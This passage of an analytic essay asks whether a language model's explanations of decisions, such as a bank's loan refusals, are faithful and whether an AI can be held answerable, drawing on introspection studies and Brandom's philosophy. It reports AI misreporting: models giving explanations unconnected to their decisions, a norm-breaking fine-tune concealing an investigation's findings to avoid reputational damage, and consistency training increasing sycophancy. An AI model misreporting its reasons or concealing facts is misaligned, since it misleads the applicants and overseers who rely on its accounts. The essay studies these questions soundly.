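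Other studies also support the worry about persuasion. Palod and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues, who found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. They also cite Sharma and colleagues, who found that people who saw an unfaithful explanation by itself rated the response as no less trustworthy than one with a genuine explanation. An applicant always sees her letter by itself. She would at least have learned from a two-sided letter that nine years in the trade counted in her favour, if they did, and she could then have asked why they did not count for more.

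In *LLM4Trust* (2026), by contrast, 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about how far one party could trust another, with and without a language model's step-by-step explanations. The explanations improved their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%, so the two rose roughly together. This need not contradict the other studies, because people who simply accept a model's explanations will do well if the model is nearly always right, and Palod and colleagues deliberately used one that was wrong half of the time. We can therefore learn little about a bank's letters from a study of readers unless we also know how often the bank's model is right. Research reviewed in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) also found that people's attitudes towards AI are a better predictor than demographic differences of whether they will notice its errors, and that those who think well of AI tend to rely on it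 too much.

### Does a model know its own reasons better than an outsider would?

An outsider who saw the application and the refusal could also write a plausible letter. If the model's own letter is no better, there is little point in asking the model. Its letter would be better if the model had privileged access, meaning information about its own workings that someone who sees only its inputs and outputs lacks.

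*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested this by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell in every model family, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. The advantage of models that write a chain of thought might come from having access to that text, but the Gemma 3 models, which do not write one, also had an advantage. The paper presents this as evidence of privileged access, and it probably is. But explanations from other families still provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of what made the explanations useful was available to any capable model that had reached the same answer.

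Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, found a way to make an outsider's guess worthless. They invented 100 characters, each with a decision to make. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a condo. Every option had five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each character scored the options by a formula:

score = weight 1 × attribute 1 + weight 2 × attribute 2 + … + weight 5 × attribute 5

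The researchers drew the weights at random from between −100 and +100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini (trained them further on a narrow task) using 50 examples of each character's choices. The examples did not include the weights. Afterwards, the models' choices closely followed the intended weights, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87.

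In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the weights behind the models' actual choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the fine-tuning, the same models had correlations of 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos does not explain the result. Squaring the fine-tuned models' correlations shows that the reported and actual weights shared between a quarter and a third of their variation. Reports this accurate would be a rough guide to what a lender cares about, but much better than nothing.

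Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, which correspond to more than half of the variation. The models also became better at reporting preferences they had held before any of this training, which suggests that they had learned something more general than reciting the characters' weights.

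Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to answer a question close to the applicant's own, which is how the answer would have changed if part of the input had been missing. They ran Qwen3-8B on exam questions with and without a hint, so they knew how the hint affected each answer. They then trained a copy of Qwen and a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how removing the hint would affect Qwen's answer. The copy of Qwen was exactly right 83.4% of the time and Llama 58.1%. Without the training, Qwen was exactly right only 8.9% of the time. It hardly ever reported that a hint had made a difference, although hints changed about half of its answers.

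The gap between 8.9% and 83.4% matters more for the bank than the gap between Qwen and Llama. If someone just asks an ordinary model for a reason, as the bank did, the model may be far less reliable than it would be after training on questions with known answers.

A model's advantage over outsiders in explaining itself is also less clear-cut than the phrase "privileged access" suggests. In a further task, Li and colleagues trained models to describe what kinds of text activate particular patterns inside Llama-3.1-8B. Its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, did this as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did worse. The researchers think that how well a model explains depends mainly on how closely its internal activity resembles that of the model it is explaining. On that view, a model explains itself well because no other model is more like it, and a sufficiently similar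 model could explain it instead.

Strictly speaking, the trained copy of Qwen was describing the original Qwen. Training changes a model, so its explanations could end up accurate about a version that no longer makes the decisions. A bank that updated its loan model every few months would have the same problem. To study this, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour and penalized it for departing from that behaviour. Its behaviour still changed a little, and they picked out the cases where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations.

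The model usually explained its new behaviour correctly, although it had never seen a correct explanation of it. Its explanations fitted the new behaviour in 79% of these cases for exam questions with hints and 82% for moral judgments of stories from an internet forum, but only 63% for requests that the model might refuse. When the researchers left out the penalty, the model's behaviour drifted further and its explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new.

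Guo and colleagues also copied internal activations from one run of the model into another and measured how far the answer and the explanation each shifted. The two shifts correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the answers and the explanations came to depend on the same computation. The researchers do not fully understand when this happens. They propose that the training explanations must stay close to the model's current behaviour, but report that one of their experiments, in which they varied the learning rate, counts against this.

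### Access and self-monitoring

These results do not show that a model observes itself making a decision. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The first is privileged access, meaning that the input alone would not be enough to produce the report. The second is that the model must represent its own states as such, the way a person does when realizing that an answer was only a guess. They give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity passes a threshold. The rule could be very reliable without anything in it monitoring the system.

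Singh and colleagues re-examined two kinds of experiment that other researchers had taken as evidence of introspection. In the first, Ji-An and colleagues sorted short descriptions of people's actions into two groups according to the activations each description produced in a Llama model, and the model learned to predict the group of a new description. Singh and colleagues gave the same task to simple classifiers that could see only the input and none of the model's later processing. The classifiers did as well as the model or better. In another version of the task, Singh and colleagues scrambled the group labels so that they were unrelated to the descriptions' meaning. The model then did little better than if it had always named the larger group. It had apparently been classifying the text, as an outsider could.

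In the second experiment, Lindsey, at Anthropic, altered Claude's activations to inject a concept and asked the model whether it noticed anything. It sometimes did. Here the model could not get the answer from its input. But altering a model also puts it in an unusual state, and Claude might have been responding to that. Singh and colleagues therefore added a condition in which they left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. They could not test Anthropic's model, so they used open-weight ones. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced the original result, but they often reported an injection when only the prompt was strange. Even when given a third option for manipulated prompts, they could not tell injections from strange prompts.

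Singh and colleagues conclude only that nobody has demonstrated introspection in models, not that models are incapable of it. They accept that Plunkett and colleagues had strong controls against the models guessing from the input, but point out that the models may have been reporting stored knowledge about themselves. Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether their models introspected.

People often know that they are impatient without noticing that impatience affected a particular decision. Similarly, the loan model might accurately report that it generally gives employment history a lot of weight, and include this in every letter where the history is short. But the letter's claim is about one application. In the experiment with the characters, the models reported the weights they would use for a type of choice, and the researchers averaged ten such reports for each character. Even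 a perfect score would have shown only that the models could accurately report their general preferences. A court could make some use of such reports, as it might use evidence of an official's habits, but it would still need to find out what happened in the applicant's case.

If the letter serves only as evidence, the second condition may not matter much. A thermometer doesn't monitor anything in the strong sense, but a regulator can rely on it as long as its reading depends on the temperature. Likewise, the regulator needs the model's report to depend on whatever decided the case, and accuracy in tests does not guarantee that.

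### Accurate reports that do not depend on the decision

Suppose a bank trains its model to report whether the postcode decided an application, and the model learns to recognize the addresses that usually lead to a refusal. Its reports would be accurate, but they would be based on the address, not on anything that happened during the decision. If the bank later changed the model so that postcodes no longer counted, the model might still report that they did.

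*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a small Llama model could report the activity of a single neuron inside it. A neuron's activity is much simpler than a reason, and the researchers could both read its exact value and change it. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model reported the activity accurately on new text. The researchers then overwrote the value while the model was running and asked again. The reports followed the new value well for some neurons in the early layers, but were no better than chance for neurons in late layers at points in the text well before the question. In those cases, the model had been working out what the value ought to be from other information, which the paper calls causal bypass.

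The remedy was to overwrite values during training too, and to train the model to report the overwritten values. This fixed most of the problem without making reports of untouched values less accurate, and it helped most on text unlike the training text, such as Bengali. The skill did not carry over to neurons or layers left out of the training. Reporting one neuron's value is also very different from reporting why a model refused a loan, where no one can identify a single value to overwrite. But the experiment shows that a model's reports can match the facts in every comparison and still be wrong once someone changes the values being reported.

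A model can also become good at making decisions before it can report on them accurately. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with the fictional characters on open-weight Qwen3 models, this time without training them to report anything. After 1,000 steps of training, the 32-billion-parameter model's choices correlated with the characters' preferences at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its own choices at only about 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the first correlation had risen to 0.92 and the second to 0.83. Smaller models learned to make the decisions about as well but never learned to report on them. In two of them, the reports tended to be the opposite of the preferences the models acted on.

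So a bank that had checked its model's decisions would have learned very little about its letters. At 1,000 steps, the model could not have explained how it sorted good borrowers from bad ones, though a manager who watched it do so might reasonably have assumed it could, since an experienced loan officer usually can. However, when Atkinson and colleagues let the 32-billion-parameter model write a chain of thought before answering, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout, though the team tried this in only one training run.

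The researchers suspect that the model could not report its preferences at first because it stored them in layers that came too late. During training, the preferences moved to earlier layers, where the parts of the model that put things into words could perhaps use them. When the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of a 14-billion-parameter model's 40 layers, its reports became markedly more accurate.

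Atkinson and colleagues also looked for a way to tell, without reading a report, whether it comes from the decision process. They identified which components of a model mattered for making choices and which mattered for reporting on them, then measured how similar the two sets were. The average similarity was 0.34 in 32 models that reported accurately and 0.08 in 32 matched models that did not. Scores in the two groups of models overlapped, so the method can distinguish groups but cannot confirm that a single model's reports come from its decision process. High similarity is evidence that they do, but low similarity proves little.

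Some models reported accurately and still had low similarity. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model might be a "correct confabulator", which gives true reports through a process unconnected with the decision. A bank could compare thousands of such a model's letters with its decisions, find nothing wrong, and still have no warning when an update meant that the letters stopped matching the decisions. Li and colleagues, who are among the most optimistic about training models to explain themselves, say that in high-stakes settings people must always check these reports against more rigorous methods. For the loan, that would mean running the application again with a different postcode, and repeating the test after every update.

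## Can an explanation justify a decision it did not cause?

All of these tests rest on the assumption that a forum should care what produced the refusal, but there is a reasonable argument that it need not. If the bank has a written policy that requires a year in the present job, the applicant's eight months make the refusal correct whatever happened inside the model. She, a regulator or a court could confirm this from two documents, without running any tests.

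Outside AI, we already accept that an explanation can justify a belief or decision it did not cause. A mathematician may believe a theorem on a hunch for years before finding a proof, and nobody rejects the proof because it came after the belief. A judge may sense early in a trial which side ought to win and find the grounds only when writing the opinion. An appeal court has no access to that hunch and does not ask for it, but checks whether the grounds in the opinion support the result.

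People who would accept an unfaithful explanation can also appeal to psychology. If humans misreport their reasons about as badly as language models do, and we still hold humans to account, then unfaithfulness alone can't disqualify an explanation.

### How well people report their reasons

The best-known evidence comes from Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one study, interviewers asked 52 passers-by in a shop to compare four identical pairs of nylon stockings and pick the one of the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

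In another study, 81 students memorized pairs of words and then did a word-association task. Learning "ocean-moon" made them more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, eight such cues doubled the frequency of the target words, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, yet they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

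Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a choice by consulting a common-sense theory about what usually causes such choices, rather than by looking inward. The explanation is right when the theory happens to fit. As evidence, Nisbett and Wilson note that people who had only read descriptions of the experiments predicted much the same influences as the participants reported. The bank's letter may come about in a similar way, from general knowledge of what lenders dislike.

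In later experiments, people gave reasons for choices they had not made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% when counting those they claimed afterwards to have noticed. Some praised features that only the rejected photograph had. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as the others.

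The effect, which the researchers call choice blindness, extends to moral opinions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave 160 people in a park a survey on a clipboard. When participants turned the page, a glued slip of paper came away, which reversed two of the statements they had rated. Someone who had agreed that governments should not monitor e-mail on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that they should. Participants corrected just under half of the reversals, and 69% accepted at least one. Many then argued coherently for the opposite of their own view.

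Nobody in these experiments exercised power over anyone, and Nisbett and Wilson deliberately looked for situations where they expected people to be wrong. They also concede that participants may sometimes have been right that another factor mattered more, and that some may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical critique, argues that sceptics misread the stocking study by confusing a decision process with its causes, and that people could introspect only the process. This may be a good defence of introspection, but it is little help to a forum, which usually wants to know the cause.

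Recent evidence is also more favorable to people's self-knowledge. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked participants to make 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, that differed on nine attributes, and then to report how heavily they had weighed each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the weights inferred from their choices at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 for films. About half of the participants in the home studies used only one attribute, which made accurate reporting easier, but without them the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices, and were paid for accuracy, estimated the weights less accurately than the participant did.

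The design resembles the experiment in which language models reported the preferences of fictional characters. Before the models had any training in reporting, the correlations there were 0.54 and 0.50. The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, but they don't support the idea that people are generally as bad as models. Like the models, the participants described how they chose across many cases, which is easier than saying what decided a single case. *People confabulate with high confidence* tries to reconcile accurate reports with choice blindness by proposing that people invent reasons when a decision had only weak support in their own minds. If so, we should trust a loan officer's stated reason least when the case was close, which is also when an applicant is most likely to dispute it.

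### The double-standard debate

Human failings led Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, to worry that we hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because we overestimate how transparent human decisions are. An experimental study by Bonezzi and colleagues, which the science writer Emma Young (2022) reported, supports the idea that we overestimate this. Judges, recruiters and doctors do not have to explain every decision, and Bonezzi and colleagues think we mind this less because we wrongly believe we understand how people decide.

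In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill sets out the argument in two premises and rejects it. The first premise is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if they are, the concern that they should be more transparent is mistaken.

Whether the first premise is true depends on what "transparent" means. If it means that decision-makers report their reasons accurately, the study of homes and films counts against the premise, at least for choices of that kind. If it means that an outsider can find out what caused the decision, the premise is often true, because a regulator can rerun a model with another postcode but cannot do that with a loan officer. But then the premise hardly helps someone who wants to excuse an unfaithful letter, because a bank has less excuse for not discovering the true cause if it is easier to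 discover in a machine.

The second premise is doubtful in any case. A defect in a machine's explanations is still a defect if human explanations share it. Witnesses often misremember, but courts still expect testimony to be accurate and look for corroboration. There may also be good reasons to ask more of a machine. Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* defends a double standard, with two arguments for demanding more transparency of algorithms than of people in certain kinds of situation. In lending, one consideration is scale. A prejudiced loan officer affects only the applicants he or she handles, while a model that counts postcodes against people does so in every branch.

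None of this refutes Zerilli and colleagues' main point that regulators should not compare machines with an imaginary, perfectly self-aware official. A bank could fairly complain if a regulator banned its model for errors in explanation that its loan officers make just as often. But that argument is about which decision-maker to use. Whether a false explanation can justify a decision is a separate question, with the same answer for the officer and the model.

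### The model as a proxy actor

Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, argue that a forum can use an unfaithful rationale. They propose treating a language model as a "proxy actor" for the purposes of an audit, and its rationale as the account, though they do not think the model is a moral agent or a legal person. They argue that a forum judges an actor by the explanation it offers, not by internal processes that cannot be observed. So even a post-hoc rationale is useful, because it shows the model's priorities among norms and lets an auditor trace them back to the training data.

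They cite Bovens for this view of forums, but his definition only partly supports it, since a forum in his sense may also ask whether the stated reason is the real one. Courts cannot observe an official's reasoning directly either, but they can compare the official's explanation with e-mails, earlier drafts and other decisions.

Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of each of three small open-weight models, LLaMA-3.2-11B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Pixtral-12B. They trained one version on rules of thumb about fairness and cheating, which an existing dataset had derived from Reddit forums such as one where people ask whether they behaved badly. They trained the other on inverted, self-interested versions of the same rules, written by a GPT model. They then gave the models 100 dilemmas, all variations on two situations. In one, a personal assistant discovers a secret that its user is keeping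 from a partner. In the other, an administrator finds that favouritism decided an appointment. The models had to choose whether to conceal or reveal the information, and give their reasons.

Each version faced the dilemmas without any special instruction, with a system prompt (a standing instruction from whoever deploys the model) favouring honesty and fairness, and with one favouring the opposite. Two of the researchers, who did not know which version had written what, then sorted a sample of 180 rationales per model by the main kind of reason given. For LLaMA, the shares were:

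| Version and system prompt | Main kind of reason |
|---|---|
| Original model, no special prompt | 40% safety rules, 40% moral principle |
| Norm-breaking version, no special prompt | 85% self-interest |
| All three versions, prompt for honesty | 100% moral principle |
| Original model, prompt against honesty | 85% self-interest |

Training clearly changed the reasons LLaMA gave. In one case, the norm-breaking version chose to say that an investigation had found no problems, to "avoid reputational damage", whereas the original model exposed the executives who had interfered. Qwen changed less, and about 70% of its reasons were still moral after the norm-breaking training. Pixtral's reasons shifted to about 65% self-interest, but its writing was often incoherent.

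The prompts make the tracing much less reliable. With the honesty prompt, the norm-breaking version of LLaMA gave only moral reasons, so an auditor reading them would have found no sign of its training. With the opposite prompt, the original model cited self-interest exactly as often as the norm-breaking version did without a prompt. An auditor reading self-interested rationales therefore could not tell from the text whether to question the people who trained the model or those who wrote its instructions.

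Nguyen and colleagues take this as support for their view, since it shows that responsibility lies partly with whoever configures the system. They sensibly recommend documenting both the training and the prompts. But people would then identify who is responsible mainly from the documentation, and the rationales would add evidence only for someone who already knows the prompt.

The frequencies of chosen keywords in the norm-breaking training data also correlated with those in the resulting models' output (0.81 to 0.90). Yet for the terms that best distinguished the two kinds of training, the rank order in the output was roughly the reverse of the order in the data (correlations of about −0.7). Some vocabulary evidently carries over, but an auditor could not use these correlations to trace one sentence in a letter to its source.

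A rationale that changes with the prompt may still be faithful, because the prompt may have changed what the model did as well as what it wrote. To find out, one would have to vary whether the stated reason applies. For example, if a model says it conceals a secret "to protect reputation", one could test whether it still conceals the secret when no one's reputation is at stake. Nguyen and colleagues did not set out to answer this, because their audit examines the account and, in their words, "not the process behind the action".

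A bank could exploit the gap by adding a line to its letter-writing prompt that asks the model to explain every refusal by a recognized lending criterion. If the model has already decided before it writes the letter, the new line would improve every letter without changing any refusals. An auditor who judged the bank by its model's rationales would still record an improvement.

On a separate test set, two language models acting as judges rated how explicitly each response stated and followed a position, and the norm-breaking versions scored highest. This should worry a forum because, as Nguyen and colleagues observe, a clear and consistent justification of a harmful act is harder to contest than a vague or contradictory excuse for it, which at least gives the reader some warning.

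### Following a reason in the next case

When a loan officer tells an applicant that eight months in a job is too short, the officer takes on an obligation to apply the same standard to similar applicants. If someone else with eight months in a job and a similar file gets a loan the next day, the first applicant can demand to know why, and "I wasn't thinking about your job when I refused you" would make matters worse. (The philosopher Robert Brandom has built a theory of language around commitments like this.) So a reason that did not cause the first decision can still constrain the second. This is a large part of why we tolerate reasons that people arrive at late. The appeal court can overlook the judge's hunch partly because the grounds in the opinion will count in later cases.

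Giving reasons for an opinion also tends to move people towards it. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, asked 140 people at a Swedish university to rate political statements on a tablet that then secretly moved two of their answers to the other side of the scale. Half of the participants only had to confirm the answers they saw, while the other half also had to explain them. Participants corrected about half of the altered answers. When they rated the statements again, a few minutes and then a week later, their opinions had shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was considerably larger among those who had explained them. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same result.

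The explanation these people first gave was false, but it had become less so a week later. The effect has limits. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) reports no change in voting intentions after participants' answers were swapped in Argentina. Participants were also less confident in the swapped answers, even when they had not noticed the swap.

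Writing a letter does not change a language model, however. Unless the bank supplies the earlier letter, the model processes the next application as though it had never given a reason to anyone. In answering the trolley problem, GPT-5.2 stated a principle and then departed from it once the genders were swapped, as one would expect if giving a reason does not constrain the next decision. Nguyen and colleagues likewise conclude that a model's recognition of a moral rule in its rationale does not predict whether it will follow the rule when pursuing a goal.

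Developers could try to supply the missing tie. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, propose training models for consistency across related cases instead of judging each answer by itself. Their scheme scores a pair of answers 0 if they stand in the required relation and −1 if they do not, and adds the average score to whatever the developer is already training for:

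training objective = usual objective + λ × average consistency score

The number λ sets the weight given to consistency. For the loan model, the pair could be one application with two different postcodes, and the required relation would be that the decisions match. The formula has to keep the usual objective because otherwise a model could be perfectly consistent by refusing everyone.

The same method can apply to a model's descriptions of itself, and Pres and colleagues distinguish two ways to train it. A developer can adjust the descriptions to fit the behaviour, which makes explanations more faithful, or adjust the behaviour to fit the descriptions, so that a model that has given employment history as its reason comes to decide by employment history. The second is closer to what a person does when they keep to a stated reason. It is still mostly a proposal, and Pres and colleagues cite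 one experiment in which consistency training made models more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Even if it worked, how reliably the model followed its stated reasons would depend on its training, and an applicant would need to see the decisions on other applicants to discover an exception.

### Preventing a repetition

Suppose a regulator reads several hundred refusal letters like the applicant's, concludes that the bank is too hard on people who have changed jobs, and orders it to accept six months' employment. The bank complies. If the postcode caused the refusals, the bank will refuse the same people again, perhaps giving "level of debt" as the reason.

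Nisbett and Wilson make a related observation about people. If shoppers knew that the position of the stockings affected their judgment, they would try to correct for it, and the effect would disappear. It persists because they attribute their choice to something else. A manufacturer who believed what the shoppers told the interviewer would have changed the fabric, even though changing the order of the stockings on the table would have made more difference to which pair sold.

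An unfaithful explanation can still be harmless to prevention if the forum can find the cause another way. An air-accident investigator does not depend on the pilot's opinion of what went wrong, and a regulator with access to the model need not depend on the letter. But in that case the letter does not help prevention, and it may have delayed a regulator who believed it.

### A good reason covering a forbidden one

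The written policy does not by itself settle the applicant's case, even though eight months is less than a year, because policies have exceptions. Suppose that 100 people with less than a year in their jobs apply from each of two districts. The bank refuses 90 from the first district and 20 from the second, where it waives the rule for most applicants. All 110 refusal letters cite the policy and accurately describe both it and the applicant, and the policy required each refusal, taken alone.

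The 90 can still complain even though they were not entitled to a loan, because neither were the 80 people in the second district who got one. The bank acted wrongly in choosing whom to excuse, and it did not mention that choice in any letter. The better the official reason, the less likely anyone is to look for another, which is one reason courts in some settings refuse to accept pretexts and justifications thought up later.

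This also shows where the comparison with mathematics fails. A proof is enough to establish a theorem, so it doesn't matter why the mathematician first believed it. But most decisions people have to account for involve some discretion. The bank could have lent to the applicant despite the eight months, so a reason that merely permits a refusal does not explain why the bank refused her in particular.

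### Which purposes can tolerate it

If a forum only wants to know whether a decision was allowed, an unfaithful explanation can be enough, provided that it states the facts correctly and cites a rule that leaves no discretion. A letter that calls her employment history "too short" without naming a threshold does not meet this condition, because "too short" implies that her history was weighed. If nothing weighed her eight months against her nine years in the trade, the forum has no judgment to assess.

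An unfaithful explanation is inadequate when the forum wants to assign blame, prevent a recurrence, or find out whether a forbidden ground played a part, because all three depend on what actually produced the decision. For these purposes, a false explanation is worse than an admission that the bank does not know, which would at least prompt someone to run the test.

The bank could avoid some of the difficulty by wording its explanation carefully. If it says "We refused your application because your employment history is too short", it is making a claim about what caused the refusal. It could instead say "Your application does not meet our requirement of twelve months in your present job", which is a claim about her file and the policy. The bank can say this honestly without knowing what happened inside the model, though it would mislead her if the bank often waived the requirement.

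What happens next matters most to the applicant. If the bank treats the twelve months as binding, she can wait four months, apply again and get the loan, whatever caused the first refusal. But if her postcode was the cause and nobody has changed the model, she will wait four months and be refused again.

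## Can an AI system itself be answerable?

Suppose the bank's letters always give the model's real reasons. The model refuses the applicant because she has been in her job for only eight months, the letter correctly gives this reason, and the model answers her follow-up questions just as accurately. If a loan officer had given her the same explanation, she could hold the officer to it. It is not obvious that she can hold a model to anything, and more accurate explanations would not settle whether she can.

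### Assertion as commitment

Much of the debate starts from Robert Brandom's theory of language, in which asserting something means taking on a commitment that other people can hold the speaker to. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) explains the theory with Brandom's example of copper. Someone who claims that an object is made entirely of copper ought also to accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it is made of aluminium. Others may ask for her reasons, and if she has none, she should withdraw the claim.

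These commitments extend to what a speaker does. On Brandom's view, a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire cannot really mean it, because the child does not know that the next thing to do is grab a favourite toy and run. A loan officer's obligation to treat similar applicants alike is a commitment of this kind. Speakers cannot decide by themselves what they are committed to, because other people keep track of it, which Brandom calls scorekeeping. A commitment, like a debt, can therefore exist whether or not the speaker feels obliged.

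Brandom contrasts the speaker with a parrot trained to squawk "That is red" at red things. If the parrot is reliable, we can conclude from the squawk that something red is nearby, just as we could from a photocell. But the parrot has not claimed anything, and it would be silly to ask for its grounds. A perfectly faithful letter might be a much more sophisticated version of the parrot's squawk. The applicant could learn from it what decided her case without anyone having told her.

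### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady think that all machine statements are like this. Their argument runs as follows:

1. To assert something is to perform an act for which one is responsible.
2. Machines cannot be responsible for what they do.
3. So machines cannot assert anything, and their statements are not testimony.
4. So a machine's statement can justify a belief or an action only where one or more people accept responsibility for it.

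Brandom's theory supplies the first premise. For the second, Sparrow and Flenady rely mainly on a near consensus among philosophers, but they also argue that we can hold someone morally responsible only if it makes sense to imagine that person feeling remorse or being punished. We tell remorse from irritation at the consequences by a person's face and tone of voice. A machine has no face or body of the right kind, so we would have no idea what it meant to say that it felt remorse, or how to check whether punishing it had worked. They admit that this reasoning is controversial, but say their argument needs only that readers accept the premise, for whatever reason.

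The fourth step seems too strong at first, because a parrot's squawk can be a good reason to believe that something red is nearby without anyone accepting responsibility for the parrot. Sparrow and Flenady would reply that somebody must have watched the parrot, found it reliable and drawn the conclusion, and that this person answers for the conclusion. That reply is fair, and it still leaves the applicant with a difference between evidence and testimony. If the letter is only evidence, she has to find out for herself whether it is reliable, whereas if it is testimony, she can take the speaker's word for it and has a complaint against the speaker if it turns out to be false.

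A more serious problem is that "responsible" may not mean the same thing in both premises. The responsibility that comes with an assertion is an obligation to justify it or take it back. Moral responsibility, which involves remorse and punishment, goes well beyond that. When a company tells investors that its profits will fall, the investors can hold it to the statement, even though a company has no face and cannot feel remorse. Sparrow and Flenady could answer that people stand behind the company's words, which is usually true. But someone who agrees that machines cannot be morally responsible might still think that a machine could be bound by its statements as a company is.

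They also anticipate a machine that can trace the connections between concepts. They note that ChatGPT could already report that red things are coloured and not green, but could not stop at a red light or be responsible for failing to stop. The point about acting is now outdated, because developers build language models into systems that carry out long tasks on their own, and the bank's model does refuse loans. Only responsibility still separates the machine from the speaker, and denying that the machine can be responsible assumes the premise in dispute.

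### Commitment and authorship

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models are not morally responsible for what they produce. In Keshet's view, moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to something. To do so, the agent must have states that mean something to it and be able to regard its actions as its own. Keshet argues that language models lack both.

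Keshet explains the first requirement with a dog and a thermometer. Someone who believes there is a dog in the yard when there isn't has made a mistake, whereas a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is malfunctioning, because its reading is about the temperature only for the people who use it. As for authorship, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and a sampling procedure then picks one, often at random. If the bank ran the same application twice, it might get a refusal and then an approval. That would not be a change of mind, because a random draw is not a choice between reasons, and being unpredictable does not give an action an author.

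Keshet is right about randomness, but this point gives the argument little support. As the paper notes, a model can also be set to produce the most probable text every time. The outcome would then no longer vary at random, but we would still not know whether the model was the author of the refusal. The argument therefore depends on the claim that nothing inside a model amounts to recognizing a reason.

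Keshet supports this claim by describing how developers train models to predict the next piece of human text, and says that sampling plays no part in training. However, developers of reasoning models also use reinforcement learning, in which the model samples whole answers and is rewarded for the successful ones. This does not show that models recognize reasons, but an argument from the training method needs to cover it. It is also unclear how much a description of the mechanism can prove. We could describe a loan officer's brain entirely in terms of cells and electrical signals, and we would not conclude from this that the officer had no reasons. Keshet replies to a similar objection that matching a person's behaviour does not establish that a system's states mean anything to it. That is true, but it does not establish that they mean nothing to it.

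Keshet's most practical point is that a model may state in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises, and in another write a justification for breaking one, without treating either statement as binding. Training for consistency might reduce such contradictions. Keshet would presumably say that a model trained this way still does not regard itself as bound, and the applicant might reasonably reply that she cares more about how the model treats the next application.

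### Playing the game of reasons

Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, uses Brandom's theory to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Brandom describes discussion as a game of giving and asking for reasons, and Marchettoni argues that an AI system that can play this game counts as a player, however complex its neural network is.

His earlier work suggests why he might find this step easy. He argued in *Brandom's Theory of the Institution of Norms* (Marchettoni 2014) that Brandom fails to separate norms from regularities of behaviour, because talk of people's attitudes towards norms can be translated into talk of their dispositions. If he is right, it is harder to say what a person bound by a reason has that a machine reliably following it lacks.

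A lot depends on what playing involves. Suppose the applicant objects that she has nine years in the trade, and the model agrees that this should have counted and withdraws its reason. The next morning it refuses someone with the same history on the same ground. Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, takes from Brandom the standard that speakers lose their entitlement to a claim when it conflicts with their other claims, and are then bound by how they repair or withdraw it. A model that keeps no record of its concessions fails this standard however well it argues. But this failure comes from how the bank has set up the model, and a system that stored its concessions and applied them to later cases would be a better player.

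Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that even a perfect player would not be answerable. Being committed means holding a position in a practice where others can challenge you, sanction you and make you bear the consequences. Commitment is therefore not a fact about the system alone, so no test of the system's behaviour could detect it. For the same reason, Fenoglio is not persuaded by experiments in which models report accurately on their own workings. An accurate report can show that a model has information about itself, but it doesn't oblige the model to defend or revise the report.

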